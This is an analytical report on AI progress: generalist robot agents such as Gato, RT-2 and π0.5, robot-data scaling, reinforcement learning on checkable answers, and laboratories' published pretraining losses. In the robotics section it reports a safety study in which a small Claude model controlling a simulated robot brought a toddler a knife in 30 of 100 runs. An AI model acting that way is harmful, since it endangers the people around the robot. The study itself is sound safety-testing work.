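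The comparison reverses when there is no more text to collect. If a field has only a billion tokens, the corrected Chinchilla constants give a data term in the loss of 1.06 for a single pass, and a larger model cannot reduce it. A method that made each token as useful as five would cut it to 0.59. Qin and colleagues distinguish training runs limited by compute, by data and by model size, and the most useful kind of improvement is different in each.

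Some parts of AI can run short of data before others. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering a large web collection leaves only about 100 million tokens for languages such as Basque, so data-saving algorithms are already valuable there. Published token counts suggest that laboratories still have some unused English web text. If compute keeps growing faster than the supply of that text, data-saving algorithms could replace data as the main source of further gains in pretraining.

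## What generalist agents show

A generalist agent is a single model that acts in many different settings, such as games, robots and dialogue. The usual example is Gato, which DeepMind introduced in 2022. If one ordinary network can learn all of these activities, architecture may no longer matter much, and progress may now depend on data. Building a generalist agent requires data that the web mostly lacks. A video of someone making tea shows what happened, but it doesn't record the joint movements a robot would need to copy.

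### How Gato works

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, using the same parameters for every task. They did this by turning all the data into one sequence of tokens.

| Material | Conversion | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Split into word pieces | 0 to 31,999 |
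| Button presses | Already whole numbers | 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint angles and forces | Scaled to between −1 and 1, then rounded to one of 1,024 levels | 32,000 to 33,023 |
| Images | Cut into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, which a small network converts directly | none |

For example, a joint reading of 0.25 is five eighths of the way from −1 to 1, so it falls in level 640 and becomes token 32,640. For each moment, the sequence contains what the agent observed, then a separator, then what it did. When Gato controls a robot, it produces the action tokens one at a time, a program converts them back into a movement, and the next observation joins the sequence.

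Gato's training resembles next-word prediction, except that only text and actions count towards the loss, so Gato never had to predict the next image. In the control tasks, it learned by imitation, predicting what a recorded agent did in a given situation.

Gato was trained on 604 tasks, of which 596 were control tasks and eight were collections of text and images. The control data totaled about 1.5 trillion tokens, mostly recordings of specialist agents that had each learned a task by reinforcement learning. Reed and colleagues found it useful to keep only episodes that scored at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained performance. Control data made up 85% of the training mixture. The main text collection supplied about 35 billion tokens, roughly a ninth of what GPT-3 trained on, which helps explain why Gato's conversation was often superficial or wrong.

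Training took about 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND approximation, less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's compute. Reed and colleagues kept the model small so that it could control a robot in real time.

### Gato against its teachers

On more than 450 of the 604 tasks, Gato scored at least half as well as the specialist it had learned from, on a scale where random actions score zero. It stacked unfamiliar blocks about as well as an earlier system built only for stacking. These results show that one ordinary design can learn from very different kinds of data.

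Gato's results don't show that learning one task helped much with the others. Reed and colleagues trained a second network of the same size on Atari games alone. It beat the average human at 44 games, while Gato did so at 23. Removing the other data therefore improved the Atari results, probably because the model was too small to learn all the tasks well. The Atari network fell short of the average human in exactly the seven games where the agents that supplied its training data had also fallen short.

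Reed and colleagues also held four tasks out of training, then fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on a few demonstrations of each. The effect of pretraining varied widely:

- **Balancing a pole and assembling parts.** Pretraining on everything worked best. Pretraining on text and images alone didn't help with the pole and made the assembly task worse.
- **Collecting apples in a 3D world.** Pretraining on similar 3D worlds was enough. Text and images helped too, perhaps because the scenes look fairly natural.
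- **Atari boxing.** A network with no pretraining did better than any pretrained one.

Transfer was stronger between closely related tasks. After fine-tuning on only 10 recordings of the test blocks, Gato matched the robot agent that had made the recordings, and it did better than that agent with 100 or 1,000. This is the main exception to Gato's general failure to surpass the agents that generated its training data. On a new task, stacking blue on green instead of red on blue, Gato succeeded 60% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. But Gato's earlier training data contained hundreds of thousands of successful stacks, and its fine-tuning data also included simulated examples of the new task.

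Without fine-tuning, Gato did not benefit significantly from being shown a demonstration of a new task. Its context held only 1,024 tokens, and two full-resolution images from the robot's cameras would take up 128 of them, so it could take in less than half a second of experience.

### "The Game is Over"

Reed and colleagues concluded that scaling up and refining the same approach could produce a useful general-purpose agent. Nando de Freitas, a senior member of the team, went further on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He said the remaining work was to make such models bigger, safer and more efficient, with better memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data".

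The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that systems like Gato use enormous amounts of data as a substitute for intelligence, and that scaling had not fixed their unreliability. He cited Gato's captions for a photograph of a baseball pitcher, two of which described players who were not in the picture. Yann LeCun agreed that scale was necessary but thought some basic concepts were still missing.

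The paper's evidence was too weak to settle this. Reed and colleagues compared three model sizes, from 79 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and found that larger ones did better after training on the same number of tokens. But they measured this on the training tasks, so it shows only that a larger model imitates its teachers better. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) likewise observed that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one model across tasks. De Freitas's own list also includes more than scale, such as innovative data and better memory, which is an algorithmic problem. His prediction was roughly right about the transformer, which remained the basis of later agents, but their developers changed much else.

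### RT-2 and Open X-Embodiment

Google's RT-2, from 2023, had a much better starting point than Gato. Researchers took an existing language model that could also process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). They called the result a vision-language-action model (VLA). Much like Gato, it rounded movements to a limited number of levels and predicted them as tokens. The main differences were its pretraining on web data and its size, up to 55 billion parameters.

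Later in 2023, Google DeepMind and other laboratories released Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million recordings from 22 types of robot. RT-2-X was a version of RT-2 trained on part of this pool. In both projects, researchers removed one ingredient at a time:

| Ingredient removed | Model | Success with it | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pretraining | RT-2, 5 billion parameters | 42% | 9% |
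| Web data mixed into robot training | RT-2, 55 billion | 63% | 52% |
| Web pretraining | RT-2-X, 5 billion | 49% | 0% |
| Recordings from one other type of robot | RT-2-X, 55 billion | 76% | 43% |
| Earlier camera images | RT-2-X, 5 billion | 44% | 15% |

The first two rows cover unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, and the others cover skills missing from the original robot's data.

The first row makes web pretraining look more valuable than it is, because a model with 5 billion parameters is too large to train from scratch on 130,000 demonstrations. RT-1, an earlier robot model with only 35 million parameters and much lighter pretraining, succeeded 32% of the time on the same kind of test. The best RT-2 model still roughly doubled that rate.

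The other robot had demonstrated the skills in the fourth row, so its data also helped in a fairly specific way, by letting RT-2-X transfer those skills to a new body. On the more general test of unfamiliar objects and rooms, RT-2-X scored 61%, about the same as RT-2.

The last row shows the effect of a change in method. Letting the model use a few earlier images as well as the current one tripled its success rate with the same recordings. In this experiment, this small change to the input mattered about as much as removing all of one robot's data.

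### The π models and SIMA 2

The company Physical Intelligence changed both data and method. Its 2024 model, π0, started from a pretrained vision-language model and learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data. It used flow matching instead of rounding movements into tokens. Flow matching adjusts random numbers in several steps into a smooth series of movements. This let π0 plan up to 50 movements for each second, whereas the largest RT-2 produced between one and three commands a second.

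In 2025, the company trained π0.5 on a wider mixture of data so that robots could do chores in unfamiliar homes. Only about 400 hours of the data came from mobile robots working in homes, and other sources provided over 97% of the examples in the first training stage. Removing the data from other robots or other places made the model much worse at chores. Removing the web data had little effect on ordinary chores but made the model worse at finding unfamiliar kinds of objects. Web pretraining seems to help robots recognise things more than it helps them move.

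More demonstrations have also solved some problems that seemed to require new hardware. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he had expected robots to need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone, after people had demonstrated the tasks by remote control.

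Expert demonstrations, however, contain few mistakes, so a model learns little from them about how to recover from its own. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent built from a pretrained multimodal model that learned to operate robots, games and computer interfaces. After supervised training alone, it rarely recovered from its mistakes. Physical Intelligence addressed this problem in late 2025 with π*0.6, which practised tasks and learned from the results by reinforcement learning. It used a value function, much like the one Ilya Sutskever thinks current models lack, to judge whether the robot was making progress. The company reported that this more than doubled the rate at which robots completed some of the hardest tasks. The practice runs supplied new data, but the model needed the new method to learn from its failures.

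DeepMind's SIMA agents followed a similar path in video games, using a keyboard and mouse. The first SIMA, in 2024, learned from recordings of people playing. Agents trained on nine games beat specialists trained on one, and an agent that hadn't been trained on a particular game played it nearly as well as that game's specialist. Gato mostly lacked this kind of transfer. SIMA may have achieved it because the games had similar controls and the instructions were all in English.

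SIMA 2 (November 2025) added Google's general-purpose model Gemini and roughly doubled the first version's success rate. It could also improve in a new game without more human recordings, by attempting tasks Gemini set and learning from the scores Gemini gave it. Data and method both changed, so the overall gain doesn't show which mattered more.

### Scaling laws for robot data

Reed and colleagues had warned that control had no web-scale dataset. Researchers have since tried to work out how much robot data would help. In a 2024 study, Lin, Hu and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water, and tested the resulting models more than 15,000 times. Success in new places rose roughly as a power law with the number of different places and objects in the training data. The number of demonstrations mattered much less, and beyond a certain number per place or object,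 adding more had almost no effect. Models trained on data that four people gathered in one afternoon succeeded about 90% of the time at two tasks in new places.

Physical Intelligence found something similar with π0.5, which, after training in about 100 homes, did nearly as well in a new home as a model that had trained there. Variety evidently helps more than repetition, which gives developers a reason to send robots to many places instead of running them all day in one laboratory.

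The largest published test is from Generalist, a robotics company. Its GEN-0 model, from late 2025, trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation data, about 17 times the waking hours of the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison. The company reported that a model's error in predicting actions on new tasks fell as a power law with the amount of pretraining data. However, models with about a billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 7 billion kept improving. Similarly, in Open X-Embodiment, a small model trained on the pooled data did worse than a specialist on robots with plenty of their own recordings, but a large model did not. Adding robot data can therefore bring little improvement unless the model is also made larger.

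These laws are much less well established than those for language models. The 2024 study covered a few simple tasks, so its exponents may not apply to folding clothes or using tools. Generalist mainly measured prediction error, and a small error at the wrong moment can still make a robot drop a cup. Neither study provides a formula like Chinchilla's for dividing a budget between robot data and model size across many robots and tasks.

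### Gemini Robotics 2.5

Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action (VLA) model is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) introduced on 10 November. Its July predecessor could already control a humanoid's whole body and adapt to a new robot within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, but was still clumsy at the most delicate tasks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the new model raised success rates by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on task type, and worked 20% to 30% faster. Google tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying bows and transferring liquids.

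In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot sorted metal brackets with a 96% success rate. Google did not disclose the number of attempts. One model kept track of the overall job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The trial is impressive as engineering, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from robot data rather than better methods or a stronger underlying Gemini model.

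### Language models without a robot policy

General-purpose models had begun to control robots directly by the time Gemini Robotics 2.5 appeared. The clearest evidence comes from RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for robot arms. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let language models choose where the arms should move, with only simple conversion software between the model and the robot. It compared the results with those of 40 specialised policies, models trained to turn a robot's observations into actions. The table gives success rates for two language models and two of those policies.

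| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 | DM0.5, the best policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 0% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 1.7% | 47.4% | 4.6% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 0% | 19.5% | 14.7% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 5.5% |
| Average | 22.5% | 0.9% | 19.3% | 6.9% |

Astra did best on tasks that were hard to understand but fairly easy to carry out. It arranged blocks to make the largest possible number 60% of the time, compared with 5% for the best policy. But it built a tower only 2% of the time, compared with 79% for the best policy. Its overall lead is also slightly inflated, because the language models received written task descriptions and the policies did not.

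Other tests found the same weakness. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded at 76% of attempts on one established benchmark but only 11% on tasks that required precise alignment and rotation. On a real robot it succeeded 40% of the time. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot found that Astra struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand when it controlled them directly. When Galbot had Astra share control of a gripper with π0.5, the two succeeded on 48% of attempts at a selection of RoboDojo tasks. That figure isn't comparable with the averages in the table, which cover all 42 tasks.

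The most varied test is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It gave models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could carry forward only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part on a conveyor. But no model ever put all the laundry into a washing machine, and the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher in 90 combined attempts.

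Fifty practice attempts are very little robot data compared with RT-2's 130,000 demonstrations, so most of the generality must have come from earlier training. Some of it may also come from the software around the model. Galbot's humanoid tests used pretrained whole-body controllers, so a walking humanoid is weak evidence that a language model has learned to walk. Before Astra's release, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks when supervising a pretrained controller.

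### Agent data or language pretraining?

Language pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 also had it and succeeded less than 1% of the time on RoboDojo through the same interface. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the newer model to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and emphasises its skill at using computers. Learning to use a computer involves looking at a screen, choosing a position and checking the result, which is somewhat like guiding a robot arm. If that training helped, some of Astra's generality came from agent data, collected from computer use rather than robots.

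Laboratories may also have trained the newest models on robot tasks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compared 21 language models and found that models that are better at coding are usually better at robot tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which on Playground's scale multiplies its odds of outscoring a rival by about nine. Playground, which sells evaluations, suspects that laboratories are fine-tuning their models for robots but has no direct evidence. Better training in spatial reasoning could produce the same pattern.

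Extra examples at the time of use seem to matter less. Zhang and colleagues found that showing Astra one demonstration did not improve its overall results. In a pilot study with five attempts per task, *VICTR* (2026) found that demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5. Zhou and colleagues did see Astra learn simple movements from demonstrations, so the benefit probably depends on the task.

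Knowledge from text also doesn't transfer fully to action. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in the same everyday situations, first in writing and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. When controlling the robot, Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so this rate is not typical. They found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings.

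Astra is also slow. In Galbot's tests, 30 seconds of humanoid movement took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours, with the simulation paused during each call. VLAs became practical partly because their designers made them small and fast, an algorithmic advantage that success rates don't measure.

### From one architecture to data

The argument that generalist agents show the importance of data is basically sound. Gato, RT-2 and π0.5 all use transformers, so the choice between a transformer and another network can't explain most of the differences between them. The removal experiments also show that web pretraining and recordings from other robots have large effects.

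But architecture is only one kind of algorithm. Flow matching, the use of earlier images and reinforcement learning all improved agents without replacing the transformer. A design that can learn every task may also learn them inefficiently. Gato's success does not rule out another network that could do the same with a hundredth of the recordings. Such a network would be especially valuable in robotics, where data is expensive.

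Gato's recordings count as data under the definitions used here, because anyone with the files could train on them. But DeepMind could make most of them only because specialist agents had already learned the tasks, each with its own reinforcement learning method and a lot of compute. Gato is a single simple model, but it depended on hundreds of these separate solutions. The web text behind RT-2 and Astra needed no such preparation, since people had written it for other reasons.

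The argument also leaves out compute. Gato, with 1.2 billion parameters, did worse on Atari when it had to learn its other tasks too, and small models in both Open X-Embodiment and GEN-0 could not make full use of their data. A larger model can hold more skills at once, so model size affects how much new data helps, even when a developer changes only the data.

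## Gains since 2024: reinforcement learning and the laboratories' own loss curves

OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's abilities partly to reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han left out when they swapped data and model designs. Progress in AI sped up at about the time laboratories began to rely on this kind of training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the change in April 2024, when the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise 90% faster than before. METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. OpenAI first released o1, the model that began the shift to long written reasoning, in September 2024. That release falls between the two estimated dates, neither of which is precise.

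A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted models released over the following six months. On the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration there.

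Progress sped up mostly on measures of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, which suggests that reinforcement learning was the cause. But laboratories also began letting models write much longer solutions in the same few months, so the timing doesn't show whether the gains came from better training or from extra computation when the models were used.

### Learning from checkable answers

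Suppose a model gets a mathematics problem whose answer is 204. It writes eight solutions, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the solutions differ. A program compares each final answer with 204 and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If two of the eight are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. The training program then makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences, without anyone having to supply a worked solution.

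If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. At a success rate of 0.01%, that chance is below 0.1%, and nearly all the computation is wasted. The method therefore requires a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes, and problems that are neither too hard nor too easy for that model.

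In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek applied a version of this method directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions grew longer during training, and it began to go back and check earlier steps, though nobody had told it to.

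### Dividing the credit

The problems and grading programs count as data, like other reinforcement learning environments, but the model's own attempts count as part of the algorithm, like AlphaGo Zero's self-play. The pretrained model's contribution includes all the data, algorithms and compute used to make it.

Most of these ingredients were available well before 2024. Jack Morris traces the basic method to 1992, and collections of mathematics problems with known answers had existed for years. The most important missing piece was probably a pretrained model strong enough to sometimes solve hard problems, although developers also had to learn how to train stably on very long solutions.

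Another DeepSeek experiment shows how hard it can be to credit data and algorithms separately. Reinforcement learning took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 47% on the same competition. Training the model instead on solutions written by the much larger R1 took it to 72.6%, but those solutions were available only because reinforcement learning had already made R1 good at mathematics.

Later gains are easier to classify. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Jared Kaplan's December essay. A new environment that improves a model counts as data progress, a more stable update rule as algorithmic progress, and more attempts per problem as more compute.

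Some of the growth in compute could only happen once. A laboratory that spends 1% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining can increase its reinforcement learning compute a hundredfold while only about doubling its total. After that, the two stages compete for the same budget. A reader of *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* proposed that this one-time growth caused the recent acceleration in METR's time horizons, and estimated that if the effect stopped soon, it would leave time horizons less than a year ahead of the older trend. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis still found reasoning models on the faster trend, so the effect had not obviously faded by then.

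### What a better method buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how the training method affects the gains from more compute. They used more than 400,000 processor-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The share of held-out problems that the model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

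R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, C is the compute used for that training, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Many choices that researchers debate, such as how to average the loss over long and short solutions, mostly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling itself. Calculating the final token probabilities at higher numerical precision, which looks like a minor engineering detail, raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Without that change, no amount of compute would get the model to 0.55, so the compute multiplier at that score is infinite.

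Other inputs raised the ceiling too. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with about a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Permanently dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time, a form of data selection, also helped. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe and, from the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, accurately predicted performance in the second half. But they worked mainly with one collection of problems, so their results can't show whether better methods or better tasks would contribute more.

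### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Pachocki writes that the methods applied after pretraining are mostly *harnessing* intelligence that comes from pretraining. Raschka (2026) similarly writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. If they are right, even gains that appeared only after reinforcement learning are partly due to pretraining.

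Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. Reinforcement learning improved results on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more problems. An invented example with two problems shows how both can be true:

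| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average on one attempt | Expected share solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 2% | 16% | nearly 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models much more reliable on some problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but eliminated rare approaches that had worked on others. They also found that training on a stronger model's solutions could add abilities the original model lacked.

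*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave even more striking evidence that training can draw out existing abilities. Rewarding a Qwen model at random raised its score on a mathematics test by 21 points, compared with 29 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards did little for models from other families. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offered a likely reason. Given the first 60% of a problem from that test, the Qwen model could often complete the rest word for word, so the problems were probably in its training data. A gain on that test is therefore weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can do elsewhere.

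Giving a model hundreds of attempts is also a flawed test of ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a solution only if its reasoning was also sound. By that standard, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept their lead on AIME problems even after many attempts.

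Longer training on more varied tasks can also change the result. For *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems from several fields. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original never solved, however many attempts it had. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue used artificial problems to control exactly what a model had already learned. Reinforcement learning extended the model's abilities when the tasks were slightly harder than those in pretraining. The model could carry a skill into a new setting only if it had at least a little pretraining on that setting.

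Reinforcement learning can add abilities, though it seems to do so by building on what a model can already do, or nearly do, after pretraining. Even when it only makes an existing ability more reliable, users benefit, because a model that is right once in 256 attempts is of little use on a problem whose answer nobody can check.

### Two laboratories publish their losses

Until November 2026, outsiders had to guess how much the leading laboratories' pretraining was improving. That month, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's pretrained models on code the company had held out from training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. At these losses, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a 40% chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra gave it 47%.

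Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's curve. Each laboratory used its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains.

Kaplan also gave capability scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The figures below come from 机器之心, and those that oaoage also reports match after rounding.

| Model | Loss, each on its developer's code | AECI |
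|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones, so small differences between the companies mean little.

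The first four rows allow a rough comparison between pretraining and the methods applied after it. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, probably because OpenAI built them on the same pretrained model or close relatives, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, which improved through pretraining instead, has a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scores 10 points higher. Post-training and longer reasoning therefore raised OpenAI's scores about twice as much as its largest pretraining effort of the period. Scores also rose across the three Claude Sonnet models, by 10.5 points in eight months, at a constant loss.

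Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. That explains how the ECI could rise faster in 2024 while many people thought pretraining had stalled.

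Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a broader estimate. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (52%, 95% interval 35% to 75%) did not depend on a lower pretraining loss.

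That half includes reinforcement learning, better fine-tuning data, training on other models' solutions and longer reasoning when the model is used. Ivanov's method can't separate their contributions. He is also unsure whether the figure applies to closed models such as Claude and GPT.

### What Kaplan means by "algorithmic"

In the same essay, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main driver of capability growth in recent years. As evidence, he disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many took far fewer, according to 机器之心.

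Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by early 2023. If training compute had grown fivefold a year, it would have been at least 125 times as large by 2026, but some of the best models have used less than five times GPT-4's compute. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the scale position, in which models improve mainly because each training run is larger.

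It counts less against the view that compute matters as a tool for finding better methods. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. The developer's total use of compute could still be enormous.

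The accounts of Kaplan's essay don't define "algorithmic", but from the context he seems to mean all software progress. He argues that training compute has become a poor guide to capability, much worse than pretraining loss. Better training text supports this argument as well as a better optimiser does, because both lower the loss at a given amount of compute. On this reading, Kaplan agrees with Millidge more than he seems to, since software could have produced most of the gains and better data could have produced most of the gains from software.

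If Kaplan meant architecture, optimisers and training procedures alone, he would be contradicting Patel and Han, who credited data with about two thirds of the software gains in pretraining. But their training runs were very small, so he could still be right about frontier models. His disclosures don't settle the question, because Anthropic has not said which datasets or methods lowered its loss.

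Anthropic also has a reason to emphasise the point. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for their strictest rules, and the company has argued since June for lowering it to 10²⁵. The general claim therefore calls for some caution, but there is little reason to doubt the compute figures on this account, and embedded outside evaluators may be able to check them.

The figures also affect efficiency estimates based on published models, many of which rely on outsiders' estimates of training compute. McCandlish says people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. If the error has grown over time, studies that rely on such estimates understate how fast efficiency has improved, but a constant error would not change the estimated rate.

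### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

Cotra and Denain fitted OpenAI's curve with two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The ratio between the two rates is uncertain because there are so few models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times.

OpenAI may have begun to train much larger models. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published those figures. GPT-4.5 allows a rough check. Andrej Karpathy said on its release that it had used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Its loss was about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, and GPT-6.2 Astra's is lower by a further 0.115. If each tenfold increase in compute continued to lower loss by about 0.034, that further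 drop would take a few thousand times GPT-4.5's compute. If compute had grown fivefold a year, it would have reached only about 15 times GPT-4.5's by the time of GPT-6.2 Astra. On these figures, larger runs explain a small part of the fall in loss.

However, the check depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information, so the loss per token rises by about 5% even if the model predicts the code equally well. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become 0.956 on the new scale. GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 would more than double, to 0.08, and GPT-6.2 Astra would need only about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute. Larger training runs could then explain much of the fall in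 loss.

The same correction would make the earlier decline steeper and could roughly halve the sevenfold ratio. The break can't be an artifact of the tokenizer change, which came in 2024. It could be an artifact only if there was another uncorrected change in early 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact for a different reason. OpenAI measured the loss on code, and recent models have trained on more code. Ivanov tested open-weight models on code, web text and miscellaneous documents, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses moved closely together, and his estimate hardly depended on which he used. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, but OpenAI may have changed its training mixture more sharply than other developers. If so, the fall in loss would reflect real progress from data in predicting code, but would exaggerate progress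 elsewhere.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small. It tested every model on the same sample, so chance affects comparisons between models less than it affects the absolute values. OpenAI's models may have written some of that code, and later models trained on similar output would predict it more accurately. Training choices can also change the loss. Kaplan points out that a laboratory could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining. A laboratory could also make its loss look better by changing the same setting, even without intending to.

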